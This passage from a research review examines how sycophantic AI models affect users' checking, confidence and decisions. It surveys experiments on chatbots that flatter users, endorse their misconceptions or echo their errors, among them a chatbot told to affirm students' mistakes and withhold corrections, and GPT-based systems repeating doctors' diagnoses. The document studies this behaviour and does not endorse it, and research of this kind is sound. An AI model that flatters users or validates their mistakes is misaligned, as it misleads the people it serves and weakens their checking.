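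Even if agreement reduces checking, people may be no worse informed than they would have been without an assistant. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each person said which way they were leaning and then made a final choice, either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one the researchers had told to be more sycophantic.

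The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up with views 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people with no chatbot. Their accuracy also improved slightly on questions with a correct answer. Extra sycophancy weakened the convergence, but people's views still ended up no further apart than with no chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to move people's views further apart.

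A sycophantic assistant can apparently still mention enough facts and objections to change a user's mind. Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices and confidence, not checking, so we can't tell whether their participants stopped looking for information or looked just as hard. But their study shows that the choice of comparison matters, because an agreeable assistant can be worse than a more candid one and still better than none. Most experiments on sycophancy do not include a group without an assistant.

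### Less checking, biased checking or siding with the assistant?

Researchers don't yet know whether agreement makes people check less often. Yazan and colleagues recorded outside checks but varied only tone, while Sharma and colleagues varied agreement but did not allow outside checks. A better experiment would ask people for their own answer first, have a chatbot agree or disagree in the same tone, and record what they open next.

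Two projects under way come close to testing this. In *The "Double Bias" in Human-AI Interaction*, Pavlyk plans to watch people solve logic problems with a sycophantic or a challenging chatbot, and expects them to verify less with the sycophantic one. The study will have only 20 to 24 participants, so it may show how people come to skip a check but can't measure how often they do. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* reports that researchers at MIT are adjusting how much an AI model flatters people and how far it bends its factual answers towards their beliefs. They plan to measure how much weight people give the AI's answer, which shows reliance rather than checking.

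There is better evidence that an agreeable assistant makes people's checking more biased. In one experiment, people whose chatbot shared their view asked markedly more one-sided questions, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment covered only three American political issues, used a 2023 model, and had people send all their queries to the chatbot. The finding probably applies to follow-up questions in a chat, but it may apply less to medical or practical questions, where people often have no side to defend.

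Moderate evidence suggests that people side with an agreeable assistant even when they check. Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed more with a warm chatbot's mistakes, even after adjusting for pages visited. Sharma and colleagues found that people agreed less with an opposing article, relative to a supportive one, after using a chatbot that took their side. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a debugging experiment, people over-relied on a sycophantic chatbot more often than on a less sycophantic one. None of these researchers recorded both what participants read elsewhere and how it affected their final answers, so people may have dismissed good evidence or never found any.

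## What happens to a user's own mistake when the assistant agrees with it?

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to debug. Each student worked on one program with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. Students achieved about half of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and almost none with the agreeing one. The experiment measured how much students relied on bad advice, not whether they checked information for themselves, and factors other than agreement may explain part of the gap.

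### Two faulty models and two chatbots

A machine-learning model learns from examples how to sort new cases. The experiment used two models, one that predicted whether a person had a high income and one that predicted whether a wine was high-quality. The researchers planted four errors in each model, listed here roughly from most to least serious.

| Income model | Wine model |
|---|---|
| Ten low earners in the data for every high earner | One measurement about a million times larger than another |
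| Model so complex that it memorises its examples (overfitting) | Model too simple to fit the data (underfitting) |
| Data divided for training and testing without shuffling | Slightly uneven mix of high- and low-quality wines |
| Categories such as occupation not properly converted to numbers | A few extreme values |

Some ideas were right for only one of the two models. For example, putting the measurements on a common scale was the most important fix for the wine model, but it makes no difference to the type of model that predicted income. A student who remembered from a lecture that data should be scaled could therefore be mistaken in the income task.

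Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either replied, another AI model compared the student's message with the answer key and listed the student's likely beliefs and misconceptions. Both chatbots received this list but not the key. The correcting chatbot had no instruction to correct students, but it did so when given the list. The agreeing chatbot was told to affirm the student's beliefs, even if they were flawed, and to suggest solutions that fitted them. It was also told not to contradict students or tell them anything they might not already know.

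The researchers first tested both chatbots on 80 questions that contained a misconception. A judging model rated the agreeing chatbot's answer more accurate 23% of the time, and the correcting chatbot's 68% of the time. On open questions without a misconception, the chatbots' accuracy did not differ significantly, and they scored about the same on standard computer-science tests. The agreeing chatbot was therefore about as capable in general but gave worse help to students who were wrong.

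### What the students did and believed

Each student wrote down some ideas about what was wrong with the code, then had 10 to 15 minutes with the chatbot. The researchers encouraged students to start from their own ideas because both chatbots had responded similarly in pilot studies to open requests such as "tell me what's wrong with the code".

They judged the repaired models by the F1 score, which combines the share of high earners (or good wines) that a model finds with the share of its picks that are right. Simple accuracy would be misleading, since a model that labelled everyone a low earner would be right about 91% of the time. Each student's result was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

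(student's F1 − faulty model's F1) ÷ (fully repaired model's F1 − faulty model's F1)

The average was 49.3% with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeing one (*p* = 0.003). Because there were only 24 students, the gap of 44.5 points has a wide 95% interval, from about 17 to 72 points. Results with the agreeing chatbot varied so much (a standard deviation of 63 points) that some students must have made the model worse.

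Students also took a quiz before and after using each chatbot. They rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Half of the statements were false, and the researchers reversed the sign of those ratings so that a positive score always meant a correct belief. For example, one false statement was that scaling was a main problem in the income model, and a student who rated it 60 scored −60.

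In Bo and colleagues' quiz, students' mistaken beliefs improved with the correcting chatbot (*p* = 0.028) and did not change detectably with the agreeing one (*p* = 0.77). Agreement seems to have left mistakes in place without making students surer of them. This supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots, and the difference was in how strongly students held them.

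Heavy users of AI seemed to be less affected. In a regression that adjusted for students' earlier scores, lighter users scored about 22 points lower on the quiz with the agreeing chatbot than with the correcting one, while heavy users scored only about 4 points lower. People may learn from experience to discount agreement. However, the estimate is imprecise, and the regression had no separate term for heavy use. If heavy users learned more from both chatbots, some of that advantage would look like resistance to sycophancy.

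To study reliance, two researchers labelled every message, reply and change to the code, and grouped them into stretches of work, each with a single aim. They counted a stretch as overreliance if the student followed the chatbot's advice into a conceptually wrong change. On a sample of sessions, their labels matched well (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But one of them had designed the chatbots and led the sessions, so the labelling was not blind.

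Students brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both about equally often (*p* = 0.83). With the agreeing chatbot, they spent significantly more of their time overrelying on it and less following good advice. They do not seem to have adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice, perhaps because most never noticed that one chatbot was more agreeable.

One student's question to the agreeing chatbot about the wine model rested on a misconception. The chatbot confirmed the idea and supplied irrelevant code for it. The student took this as a sign of being on the right track and, when the code would not run, spent several more exchanges trying to fix it, without success. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards. The student worked on getting the code to run without asking whether the model needed it.

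All the students could check the advice independently by running the program and looking at the model's scores, but beginners would have found the results hard to interpret. In the wine model, fixing the underfitting had no obvious effect until the measurements were on a common scale, so a correct fix could look like a failure. The researchers did not compare how often students using each chatbot tested its advice or looked elsewhere.

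Correction did not always work. Another student told the correcting chatbot that the income model was probably not overfitting because it had only six features. The chatbot explained that the model was overfitting, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable.

### Was it the agreement or the missing information?

The chatbots differed in more than agreement. When a student had the wrong theory, the correcting chatbot could point towards the real fault, while the agreeing one was instructed not to mention it. The student who got stuck on the wine model said that the correcting chatbot "gave me ideas that I didn't think of before", and students overall rated it higher for suggesting alternatives. Students might have done just as badly as they did with the agreeing chatbot if they had used one that neither endorsed their theories nor mentioned the real fault.

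Researchers could separate these explanations with a chatbot that praised the student's theory and then mentioned the real fault. If students did as well with it as with the correcting chatbot, missing information would explain the gap. If they ignored the real fault after hearing that they were right, the agreement itself would be doing harm. A group with no chatbot would also help, because the 4.8% improvement with the agreeing chatbot is statistically indistinguishable from zero and could mean that it held students back or that it didn't help.

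In ordinary use, an assistant that endorses a user's mistake will often also leave out the correction. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), which reports an experiment on guessing a rule about numbers, treats sycophancy as a bias in the selection of evidence the user sees. The combined effect of agreement and a missing correction may therefore matter more to the user than the effect of agreement alone.

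Ordinary assistants agree with users far less consistently than the one in the experiment. *Check My Work?* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 switched to the user's suggested answer on 6% of questions. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested two later models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as tutors. A simulated student stated a misconception, received a reply, and then pressed the tutor to agree by citing class notes, using advanced jargon or asking not to be told they were wrong. Each tutor validated the misconception in about 14% of its replies to this pressure.

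The GPT-5.2 tutor gave in more often to emotional appeals (18.1%) than to jargon (7.7%), while the Claude tutor gave in more often to jargon (17.9%) than to emotional appeals (8.9%). The true rates may be higher, because Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed 98 replies that two judging models had both passed and reclassified 10 as sycophantic. They did not test whether real students learned less. Still, their figures suggest that most students would not encounter an assistant that agrees with nearly every mistake, as the one in the debugging experiment did.

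### How users' errors spread into the AI's advice

An assistant can repeat a user's mistake back to them even if nobody has told it to agree. For *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) recruited 60 people with little experience of chatbots and an average age of 50. In each of four hypothetical survival scenarios, participants made their own ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. The researchers compared these rankings with experts' answers, which they did not show to GPT-4o.

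They scored each ranking by how well its top six items matched the experts' ranking, using NDCG, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to higher places. In the usual version, place *i* has a weight of 1/log₂(*i* + 1), so first place has a weight of 1 and sixth place has a weight of about 0.36. They scored the AI's advice the same way. When a conversation did not state GPT-4o's final recommendation, they used a second AI model to infer it.

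People who started with worse rankings received worse advice. If one participant's first ranking scored 0.10 lower than another's, the AI's advice to that participant tended to score about 0.05 lower (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08). Participants' first lists contained an average of 2.2 items that, according to the experts, did not belong. Each extra wrong item in a participant's list was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the AI's recommendations.

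The researchers also measured error carryover, the share of a participant's wrong items that the AI repeated. Advice that repeated all of them scored 0.39 lower than advice that repeated none, but repeating wrong items lowers the score almost by definition. Participants' final rankings are more informative, and these scored about 0.09 lower when the AI had repeated all of a participant's errors than when it had repeated none. Participants therefore seem to have kept some of the errors the AI repeated, although the effect was modest.

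After the researchers accounted for errors carried over from the user's list, advice that shared more items with that list was better, presumably because many of those items were right. An assistant that rejected everything users proposed would avoid repeating their errors but would also throw out their good ideas.

Koyuturk and colleagues call this pattern "contextual sycophantic dependence", but they acknowledge that sycophancy may not explain GPT-4o's behavior. Language models are more likely to reuse words already prominent in a conversation, so GPT-4o could have repeated a wrong item just because the user had mentioned it. Training a model to be less agreeable might not prevent this.

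### Did a lesson in AI literacy help?

After the first two scenarios, all participants watched a short video about AI, which included a warning about sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them five general tips on writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned more about monitoring the AI's agreement and their own bias, along with five strategies for countering sycophancy, such as leaving their assumptions out of the prompt, asking for a critical evaluation and requesting supporting evidence.

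The special lesson did not detectably reduce error carryover (*p* = 0.71), but it did make GPT-4o less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same place as the participant had. The odds of this were about a quarter of what the comparison group's results would predict (odds ratio 0.26, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.73). For example, if GPT-4o would otherwise have copied the position of 30% of wrong items, the lesson would have cut that to about 10%.

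The AI also became less likely to arrange the wrong items in the participant's order. But the group that received the lesson had started with more of this mirroring than the comparison group, so some of the fall could be a return to a more typical level.

Koyuturk and colleagues describe the reduced mirroring as an improvement in the AI's advice. The improvement was limited, because the AI still returned the wrong items, only in different places. Neither the special lesson nor the passage of time had a significant effect on the accuracy of participants' final rankings (all *p* > 0.44). Because both groups had heard about sycophancy in the first video, the experiment can't show how either would compare with people who had no lesson.

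The strategies also kept participants inside the chat, and the researchers did not record whether anyone checked the AI's advice elsewhere.

### When a mistake returns as confirmation

GPT-4o might have recommended some of the same wrong items without seeing the participants' lists, since people and AI models can make the same mistakes. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) offers a better comparison. In this trial of 70 American doctors, some gave an AI system only a description of a patient, while others first made their own three diagnoses and included them with the description. The system, a customised version of GPT-4, was told to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers.

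The AI was supposed to analyze each case independently, but the doctor's answers seem to have influenced it. In a sample of 29 cases where it had seen those answers, its analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 matched cases where it had seen only the patient's details. The AI listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat all three of the doctor's and still add two. A doctor who read the list would have seen what looked like independent support for their own ideas, though the AI was probably repeating some of them from the doctor's answers.

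Everett and colleagues ran this comparison only after noticing the pattern in transcripts, and they did not separate correct diagnoses from mistaken ones. The doctors who gave their answers first still improved overall, from 75% to 82%, after they saw the AI's response, so a response that repeats a doctor's answer can evidently also add something useful. But someone who wants a separate opinion from an AI would do better to ask before revealing their own, since telling the system to ignore it was not enough.

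Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested how people respond when an AI recommends the answer they have already chosen. They asked 81 people to choose among three diagnoses for a described patient and rate their confidence. A recorded AI voice then recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one, with a short explanation in both cases. In the debugging experiment, by contrast, the agreeing chatbot withheld information.

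People changed their diagnosis in 1.2% of cases when the AI agreed and 45.7% when it disagreed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. But a sensible person would also be more likely to reconsider after an objection than after agreement. The changes in confidence are more telling, since confidence rose after agreement and barely changed after disagreement. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so they could not tell whether the added confidence was justified.

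People also took longer to decide after the AI contradicted them. They had no other source to consult, so they may have been checking their own reasoning or just needed time to weigh an unfamiliar diagnosis.

Expertise does not necessarily protect people from this. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's recommendation matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the error, which the earlier researchers called "false confirmation". Time pressure weakened this effect, so a lack of time to check is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

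## Why would agreement make checking feel unnecessary?

A user whose assistant agrees with them might skip a check for any of four reasons. They may not look for faults in an answer they wanted to hear. They may feel more certain and take that feeling as a sign that they have thought enough. They may decide that the assistant knows the subject because it reached the same answer they did. Or they may sense that it means well and stop watching for mistakes. Researchers had described all four reasons before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Experiments with AI have since tested parts of each, but they usually measured confidence or trust and not whether users checked the information.

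### People look harder at bad news

Ditto and Lopez (1992) told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a paper strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. The people hoping for green waited much longer before they accepted the result, according to the psychologist Dan Gilbert, whose account appears in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. People with bad news were also more likely to recheck the result.

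Ditto and Lopez also asked people to judge a student's intelligence from a stack of mostly unfavorable cards, and to stop reading when they had reached a firm conclusion. People who liked the student kept reading, apparently hoping to find favorable evidence, while people who disliked the student stopped after a few cards. Both experiments measured how much evidence people wanted before they stopped, so they come closer to measuring checking than most research on chatbots does.

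According to *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002), people who like a claim implicitly ask "Can I believe this?" and can nearly always find some supporting evidence, while people who dislike it ask "Must I believe this?" and look for a flaw.

In a test of this, 44 students filled out a questionnaire that classified each of them as high or low in "emotional lability", or how strong and changeable their emotions were. The students then had to test a claim about a group of monks and rabbis, for example that everyone with low lability had died early. Each of four cards stood for one man, with his lability on one side and whether he died early or late on the other. The visible sides were "low", "high", "early death" and "late death", and students could turn over two cards. The right choices are "low" and "late death", because only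 a man with low lability who died late would disprove the claim. Most people forget the "late death" card.

When the claim implied that the student's own type died young, 11 of 24 students chose correctly, compared with 2 of 20 when it concerned the other type. Dawson and colleagues note that offering people money for the right answer has not helped much on this task. Wanting a particular claim to be wrong seems to matter more than wanting to be right in general.

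The success rate among the unthreatened students, 10%, was roughly what researchers usually see on this puzzle. So good news doesn't seem to have made students more careless than normal, whereas bad news made them more careful. If chatbots have the same effect, users whose assistant agrees with them may check about as rarely as they would with no assistant, while an assistant that disagrees prompts checks that wouldn't otherwise have happened. An experiment that compares only an agreeing chatbot with a disagreeing one can't show whether agreement reduces checking or disagreement increases it.

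An assistant may still make things worse by supplying reasons. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, concluded that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find a justification that seems reasonable. The man who wants to believe that coughing stops a heart attack might struggle to explain why it would, but a sycophantic assistant can give him a paragraph on chest pressure and blood flow in seconds.

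Experiments with AI give this account limited support. People responded to unwelcome messages with more effort, taking longer over a diagnosis when an AI contradicted them and writing fuller replies to a chatbot that challenged them. Naveed and Fain had 198 people draft two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour, and revise them after at least two rounds of AI feedback. People expanded their drafts more when the assistant was instructed to be objective than when it was mildly sycophantic, though an AI model graded the final emails as no better. All of these studies measured effort within the task, and a person can put in more effort without consulting anything new.

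### Feeling right is a reason to stop

People seldom know whether they are right, so they decide whether to keep thinking by how sure they feel. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) compare this to a thermostat, which can start a furnace or shut it off. People act on an answer when they are confident in it and hesitate or gather more information when they are unsure.

Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook (2011) gave people a reasoning problem, asked for the first answer that came to mind and a rating of how right it felt, and then let them reconsider for as long as they liked. The more right the answer felt, the less time people spent reconsidering and the less often they changed it. Further experiments in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* found that answering quickly contributed to this feeling, whether or not the answer was correct, and that the feeling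 then predicted how much more thinking people did.

Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018) extended the idea from thinking to seeking information. Their participants judged the average colour of a group of shapes and could accept a small penalty to see more evidence before answering. Two kinds of difficult display were designed so that people were equally accurate on both but less confident on one, and they asked for more evidence more often on that one. The design separates confidence from accuracy, which usually rise and fall together. If an assistant's agreement makes people surer without making them more accurate, the result suggests they would look for less information. But judging colours takes seconds and has no personal stakes, whereas looking up a medical claim takes more steps and people have more reasons to do it.

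### Do agreeable chatbots make people surer?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this, with 3,285 people across three experiments. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in an article for the psychology news site PsyPost.

In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their view, another with a chatbot instructed to question it, and a third with the default GPT-4o. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and switched the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

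Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became 4.04 percentage points more certain, and their attitudes became 2.68 points more extreme. A disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the ordinary chatbot did not significantly raise extremity, so these effects apply to a chatbot told to be sycophantic.

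A four-point rise is small. Someone who was 70% certain would end up about 74% certain, which would probably affect checking only among people who were already close to looking something up. But the rise followed a single brief conversation about issues on which many Americans made up their minds years ago. Certainty may rise more on questions people have hardly thought about.

In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to test which part of sycophancy made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots offered facts about the issue, and others only validated or only disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, the sycophantic ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones did. When they gave none, the researchers found no difference. Validation made people enjoy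 the conversation more, but one-sided facts caused the changes in extremity and certainty.

So hearing "you're right" may not be enough to make people more certain. They seem to respond to what looks like evidence, and a user who has just read five facts supporting a view, and none against it, may reasonably feel that they have already looked into it. If so, an assistant could make users less motivated to check without praising them, and removing the praise from a sycophantic assistant would not fix most of the problem.

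Greater confidence is sometimes justified. After talking to an ordinary chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more confident that they had made the best decision for them, but they were also slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. Some of them would have been right to feel less need to check. By contrast, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that an ordinary chatbot made people more confident about a number rule, though most of them never discovered it. In that experiment, the chatbot chose the examples and everyone completed exactly three rounds, so nobody could stop early or try their own examples.

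Challenging users seems to have the opposite effect on their confidence. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with an assistant, for up to seven exchanges on each topic. People whose assistant had instructions to be objective were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than people who used the default assistant, but they were not detectably more likely to change it. Someone who is less sure of an opinion but still holds it might look for more information, but the experiment ended without testing this.

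Confidence in an answer and confidence in oneself may affect checking differently. In the survey of workers by Lee and colleagues, people who were more confident in their own ability to do a task or judge the AI's output reported more critical thinking. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots also inflated people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence. A flattered user might therefore feel less need to check a particular answer but more able to judge it. These effects could partly cancel out, although feeling intelligent doesn't mean that a user knows how to evaluate, for example, a legal contract.

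### Agreement as a sign of competence

People often can't find out how accurate an AI system is. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback Is Limited*, ran three experiments on how people decide whether to rely on a model in that situation. When participants had no information about a model's performance, they relied on it more if it had agreed with them on the cases where they felt confident. The influence of agreement changed once participants learned the model's overall accuracy.

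This rule is often sensible. A gardener who knows that tomatoes need sun has good reason to doubt an adviser who recommends deep shade. But the rule works only if the adviser answers independently. An assistant that repeated whatever its user believed would pass the gardener's test every time, even if it had no information about tomatoes beyond what the gardener had told it.

Agreement also gives the assistant a reputation for competence that carries over to later claims, whereas its other effects concern the claim under discussion. The gardener might later ask about a heart attack, have no opinion of his own, and accept the answer because the assistant seemed right about tomatoes. This resembles complacency, except that the assistant's reputation comes from agreeing rather than from being reliable.

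Studies of chatbots give this idea mixed support. Agreement raised trust in some of them, including one in which the chatbot adapted to the user's stance without paying compliments. But the students in *Invisible Saboteurs* rated the agreeing and correcting chatbots about equally reliable and helpful. Their programs' scores may have given them other evidence to judge by, and they did report less improvement with the agreeing chatbot. Its agreement may also have made up for its poor results, and students might have given lower ratings to a chatbot that had equally poor results but didn't agree with them.

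More agreement doesn't always make users think better of an assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the chatbot less useful when the researchers made it more sycophantic. Naveed and Fain's participants trusted the objective assistant less than the default one, but did not trust the sycophantic ones significantly more than the default. Since the default assistant already agreed with users most of the time, disagreement may reduce trust more readily than extra agreement increases it.

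Even a user who thinks highly of an assistant may look up a medicine dose, because checking takes a minute and a mistake could be fatal.

### Does apparent goodwill lower people's guard?

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) gave the name "epistemic vigilance" to the ways people protect themselves from being misinformed by others. People depend on information from others, who can be mistaken or dishonest. In this account, people therefore consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the claim fits with what they already believe.

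Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found that children as young as three preferred to believe a kind speaker over a mean one. In adults, suspicion can also improve how well they test a claim. Dawson and colleagues describe an experiment by Fiedler and Hertel (1994) in which participants used the same kind of card puzzle to test the claim that anyone who takes a certain drug becomes immune to AIDS. Participants read that the drug's maker might be disreputable and were told to try to prove the claim false. About 35% chose the right cards, compared with around 20% in a typical study. Some of that improvement may come from the instructions, which usually produce a modest gain even without suspicion.

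A warm assistant that agrees with its user should cause little alarm, since it seems friendly and its message fits what the user already thinks. The habits people bring from human conversation may also mislead them. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, points out that how certain a person sounds is usually some guide to how likely they are to be right. A chatbot's certainty may owe more to its tendency to stay consistent or to please the user. Du and colleagues cite studies in which people responded warmly to flattery from a computer and rated it more highly, even when they recognised that the flattery was insincere or inaccurate. They add that flattery between people often has witnesses, who may laugh at it, while a conversation with an assistant is usually private.

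Mercier, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, has since argued that people are much less gullible than many fear. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) and the book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he reviews evidence that propaganda, advertising and political campaigns mostly fail to change people's minds. People tend to reject claims that clash with their beliefs unless they hear good arguments or have good reason to trust the source.

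This is more reassuring about assistants that try to talk people into something new than about sycophantic ones, because an assistant that agrees isn't asking anyone to change their mind. If people notice a false claim mainly when it conflicts with what they believe, they will be good at resisting other people's mistakes but poor at catching their own when an assistant repeats them. The man with the coughing theory might well reject a chatbot's advice to treat a heart attack with vinegar, but not question it if it agreed with him about coughing.

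The best evidence that warmth itself makes people less wary is still the browser-tracking experiment, but its finding about wrong answers was fragile. Other findings suggest that warmth matters less than agreement. In three experiments with 2,405 people, published in Science, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy made people more convinced they were in the right across the response styles tested. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a "spoonful of sugar" effect, in which flattery helps people accept criticism, and found no evidence of one, though we would expect it if flattery made people less wary in general.

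*Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, proposes that feeling understood and validated by an assistant may be enough to convince someone of an idea, whatever the idea is. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment counts against this as a general rule, since validation without facts had no detectable effect on how extreme people's views became. However, their participants had one short conversation about politics. A person who talks to a chatbot every night about a private theory may come to depend on its approval in a way that an online survey can't reproduce.

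### Where the explanations disagree

All four explanations predict that people will check a typical sycophantic reply less, because it is welcome, reassuring, in line with the user's opinion and friendly. Their predictions differ for less typical replies. The table shows the expected change in checking, compared with a neutral reply that takes no side.

| What the assistant does | Welcome news | Confidence | Competence | Goodwill |
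|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, in a flat tone, with something the user hopes is true | Less | Less | Less | Little change |
| Disagrees warmly with something the user hopes is true | More | More | More | Less |
| Agrees, in a flat tone, with something the user fears is true | More | Less | Less | Little change |
| Makes an unrelated new claim after agreeing many times | Little change | Little change | Less | Less, if the tone is warm |

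Suppose an assistant tells the man that it's wonderful he is looking out for his father, but that coughing will not help. The correction is unwelcome, should make him less sure, and may make him doubt that the assistant knows much about hearts. Each of these gives him a reason to look it up, though doubts about the assistant's competence could also lead him to ignore it altogether. If goodwill matters most, he will accept the correction without checking. That would do no harm here, because the assistant is right, but a warm assistant could mislead him just as easily by wrongly correcting a true belief. An experiment on warm disagreement should therefore include some wrong corrections.

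People may leave a claim unchecked because they already believe it or because they want it to be true, and fears help separate these two effects. Edwards and Smith (1996) discuss the widely accepted idea that people take arguments at face value when these fit their prior beliefs and scrutinise them when they don't. Most people like to hear that their beliefs are right, so they usually want the conclusion they already believe. But a woman who is afraid that a mole on her arm is cancerous hopes she is wrong. If an assistant tells her that the mole does look suspicious, it has agreed with her and probably made her surer, but it hasn't given her the answer she wanted. If desire matters more than belief, she will look for a second opinion. A real patient would have to see a doctor for treatment anyway, so researchers would need a case where people's only reason to look further is to find out whether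 the claim is true.

Users seem able to distinguish an assistant's tone from its agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures how far people think a chatbot agrees uncritically, fawns over them and sounds excited. People's ratings of chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy differed by 2.17 standard deviations for uncritical agreement and 1.85 for fawning, but only 0.46 for excitement. A scale like this could confirm that people see a warm chatbot that disagrees as both warm and disagreeing.

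### The untested chain

Researchers have rarely tested in one study whether agreement raises confidence and whether that confidence then reduces checking. Rathje and colleagues showed that sycophancy can make people more certain, but did not observe whether their participants then looked anything up. Desender and colleagues found that people seek less information when they feel surer, though no one in their experiment was told they were right. Combining these findings means assuming that confidence gained from a chatbot's agreement affects checking in the same way as confidence in one's own eyesight.

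Cheng and colleagues came fairly close to measuring whether agreement reduces checking. In their experiments, sycophancy made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict. The other person in a quarrel is often the best available source on what happened, so someone who doesn't want to make up is less likely to hear the other side. But willingness to repair a conflict is an imperfect measure of checking, because a person can apologise without asking any questions, or ask a mutual friend what they think and never apologise.

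The whole chain is hard to test partly because the effect may be small. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each extra point of certainty lowers the chance of checking by half a percentage point. In a simple model, the 4-point rise in certainty would reduce checking through this route by 2 points, say from 50% to 48%. An experiment in which each person makes one decision would need nearly 10,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Over many months and many millions of users, a drop of that size could still leave a lot of mistakes uncaught.

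Researchers could use far fewer participants if each one made many decisions, as in Desender and colleagues' experiment. For example, participants could rate their confidence each time a chatbot responded to one of their answers, then choose whether to accept a small penalty to open a source. If they opened fewer sources when they were more confident, that wouldn't prove that confidence was the cause, because agreement might also have made the chatbot seem more competent. The researchers would have to raise people's confidence in some other way, such as making half of the questions feel easier without changing their difficulty, and see whether checking fell by as much.

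## Would a perfectly rational user also be misled?

Mathematical models suggest that an agreeable assistant can mislead even a user who is immune to wishful thinking and never mistakes feeling sure for being right. Most of these models describe ideal reasoners who follow Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should change a probability. If such a user believes that the assistant would object to a false claim, its agreement gives her evidence that the claim is true and good reason to check less. She goes wrong when the assistant objects less often than she thinks.

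### What agreement is worth as evidence

Suppose a traveller is 60% sure that her ticket is valid on an earlier train, and an assistant agrees with her. This assistant agrees with 95% of users' true claims and 20% of their false ones. Of 100 travellers in her position, 60 have valid tickets, and the assistant agrees with 57 of them. It also agrees with 8 of the 40 whose tickets are invalid. So 57 of the 65 travellers it agrees with are right, and she should now be about 88% sure.

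A more agreeable assistant might agree with the same 95% of true claims but 80% of false ones. It would agree with 32 of the 40 travellers with invalid tickets. 57 of the 89 travellers it agreed with would be right, so its agreement should raise her confidence from 60% to only 64%.

Under Bayes' rule, the traveller multiplies her initial odds of being right (60 to 40, or 1.5) by the assistant's rate of endorsing true claims divided by its rate of endorsing false ones. That ratio is 4.75 for the discerning assistant and about 1.19 for the agreeable one. If an assistant endorsed 95% of all claims, true or false, the ratio would be 1 and its agreement would be no evidence that she was right.

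The agreeable assistant's objections are weaker evidence too. Of every 11 objections it made to these travellers, 3 would be to valid tickets, so an objection should lower her confidence that her ticket is valid to 27%, compared with 9% if the discerning assistant had objected.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether the traveller should check depends on the costs as well as on her confidence. A check pays when:

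chance of error × cost of the error × chance that the check catches it > cost of checking

Suppose a user would be fined £50 for travelling on an invalid ticket. A clerk at the ticket office always knows the answer, but the user would pay £10 to avoid the queue. If the discerning assistant has agreed with her, the chance of error is about 12%, so checking would save her about £6 on average and she should skip it. If the agreeable assistant has agreed with her, the chance is 36%, so checking would save her about £18 on average and she should join the queue.

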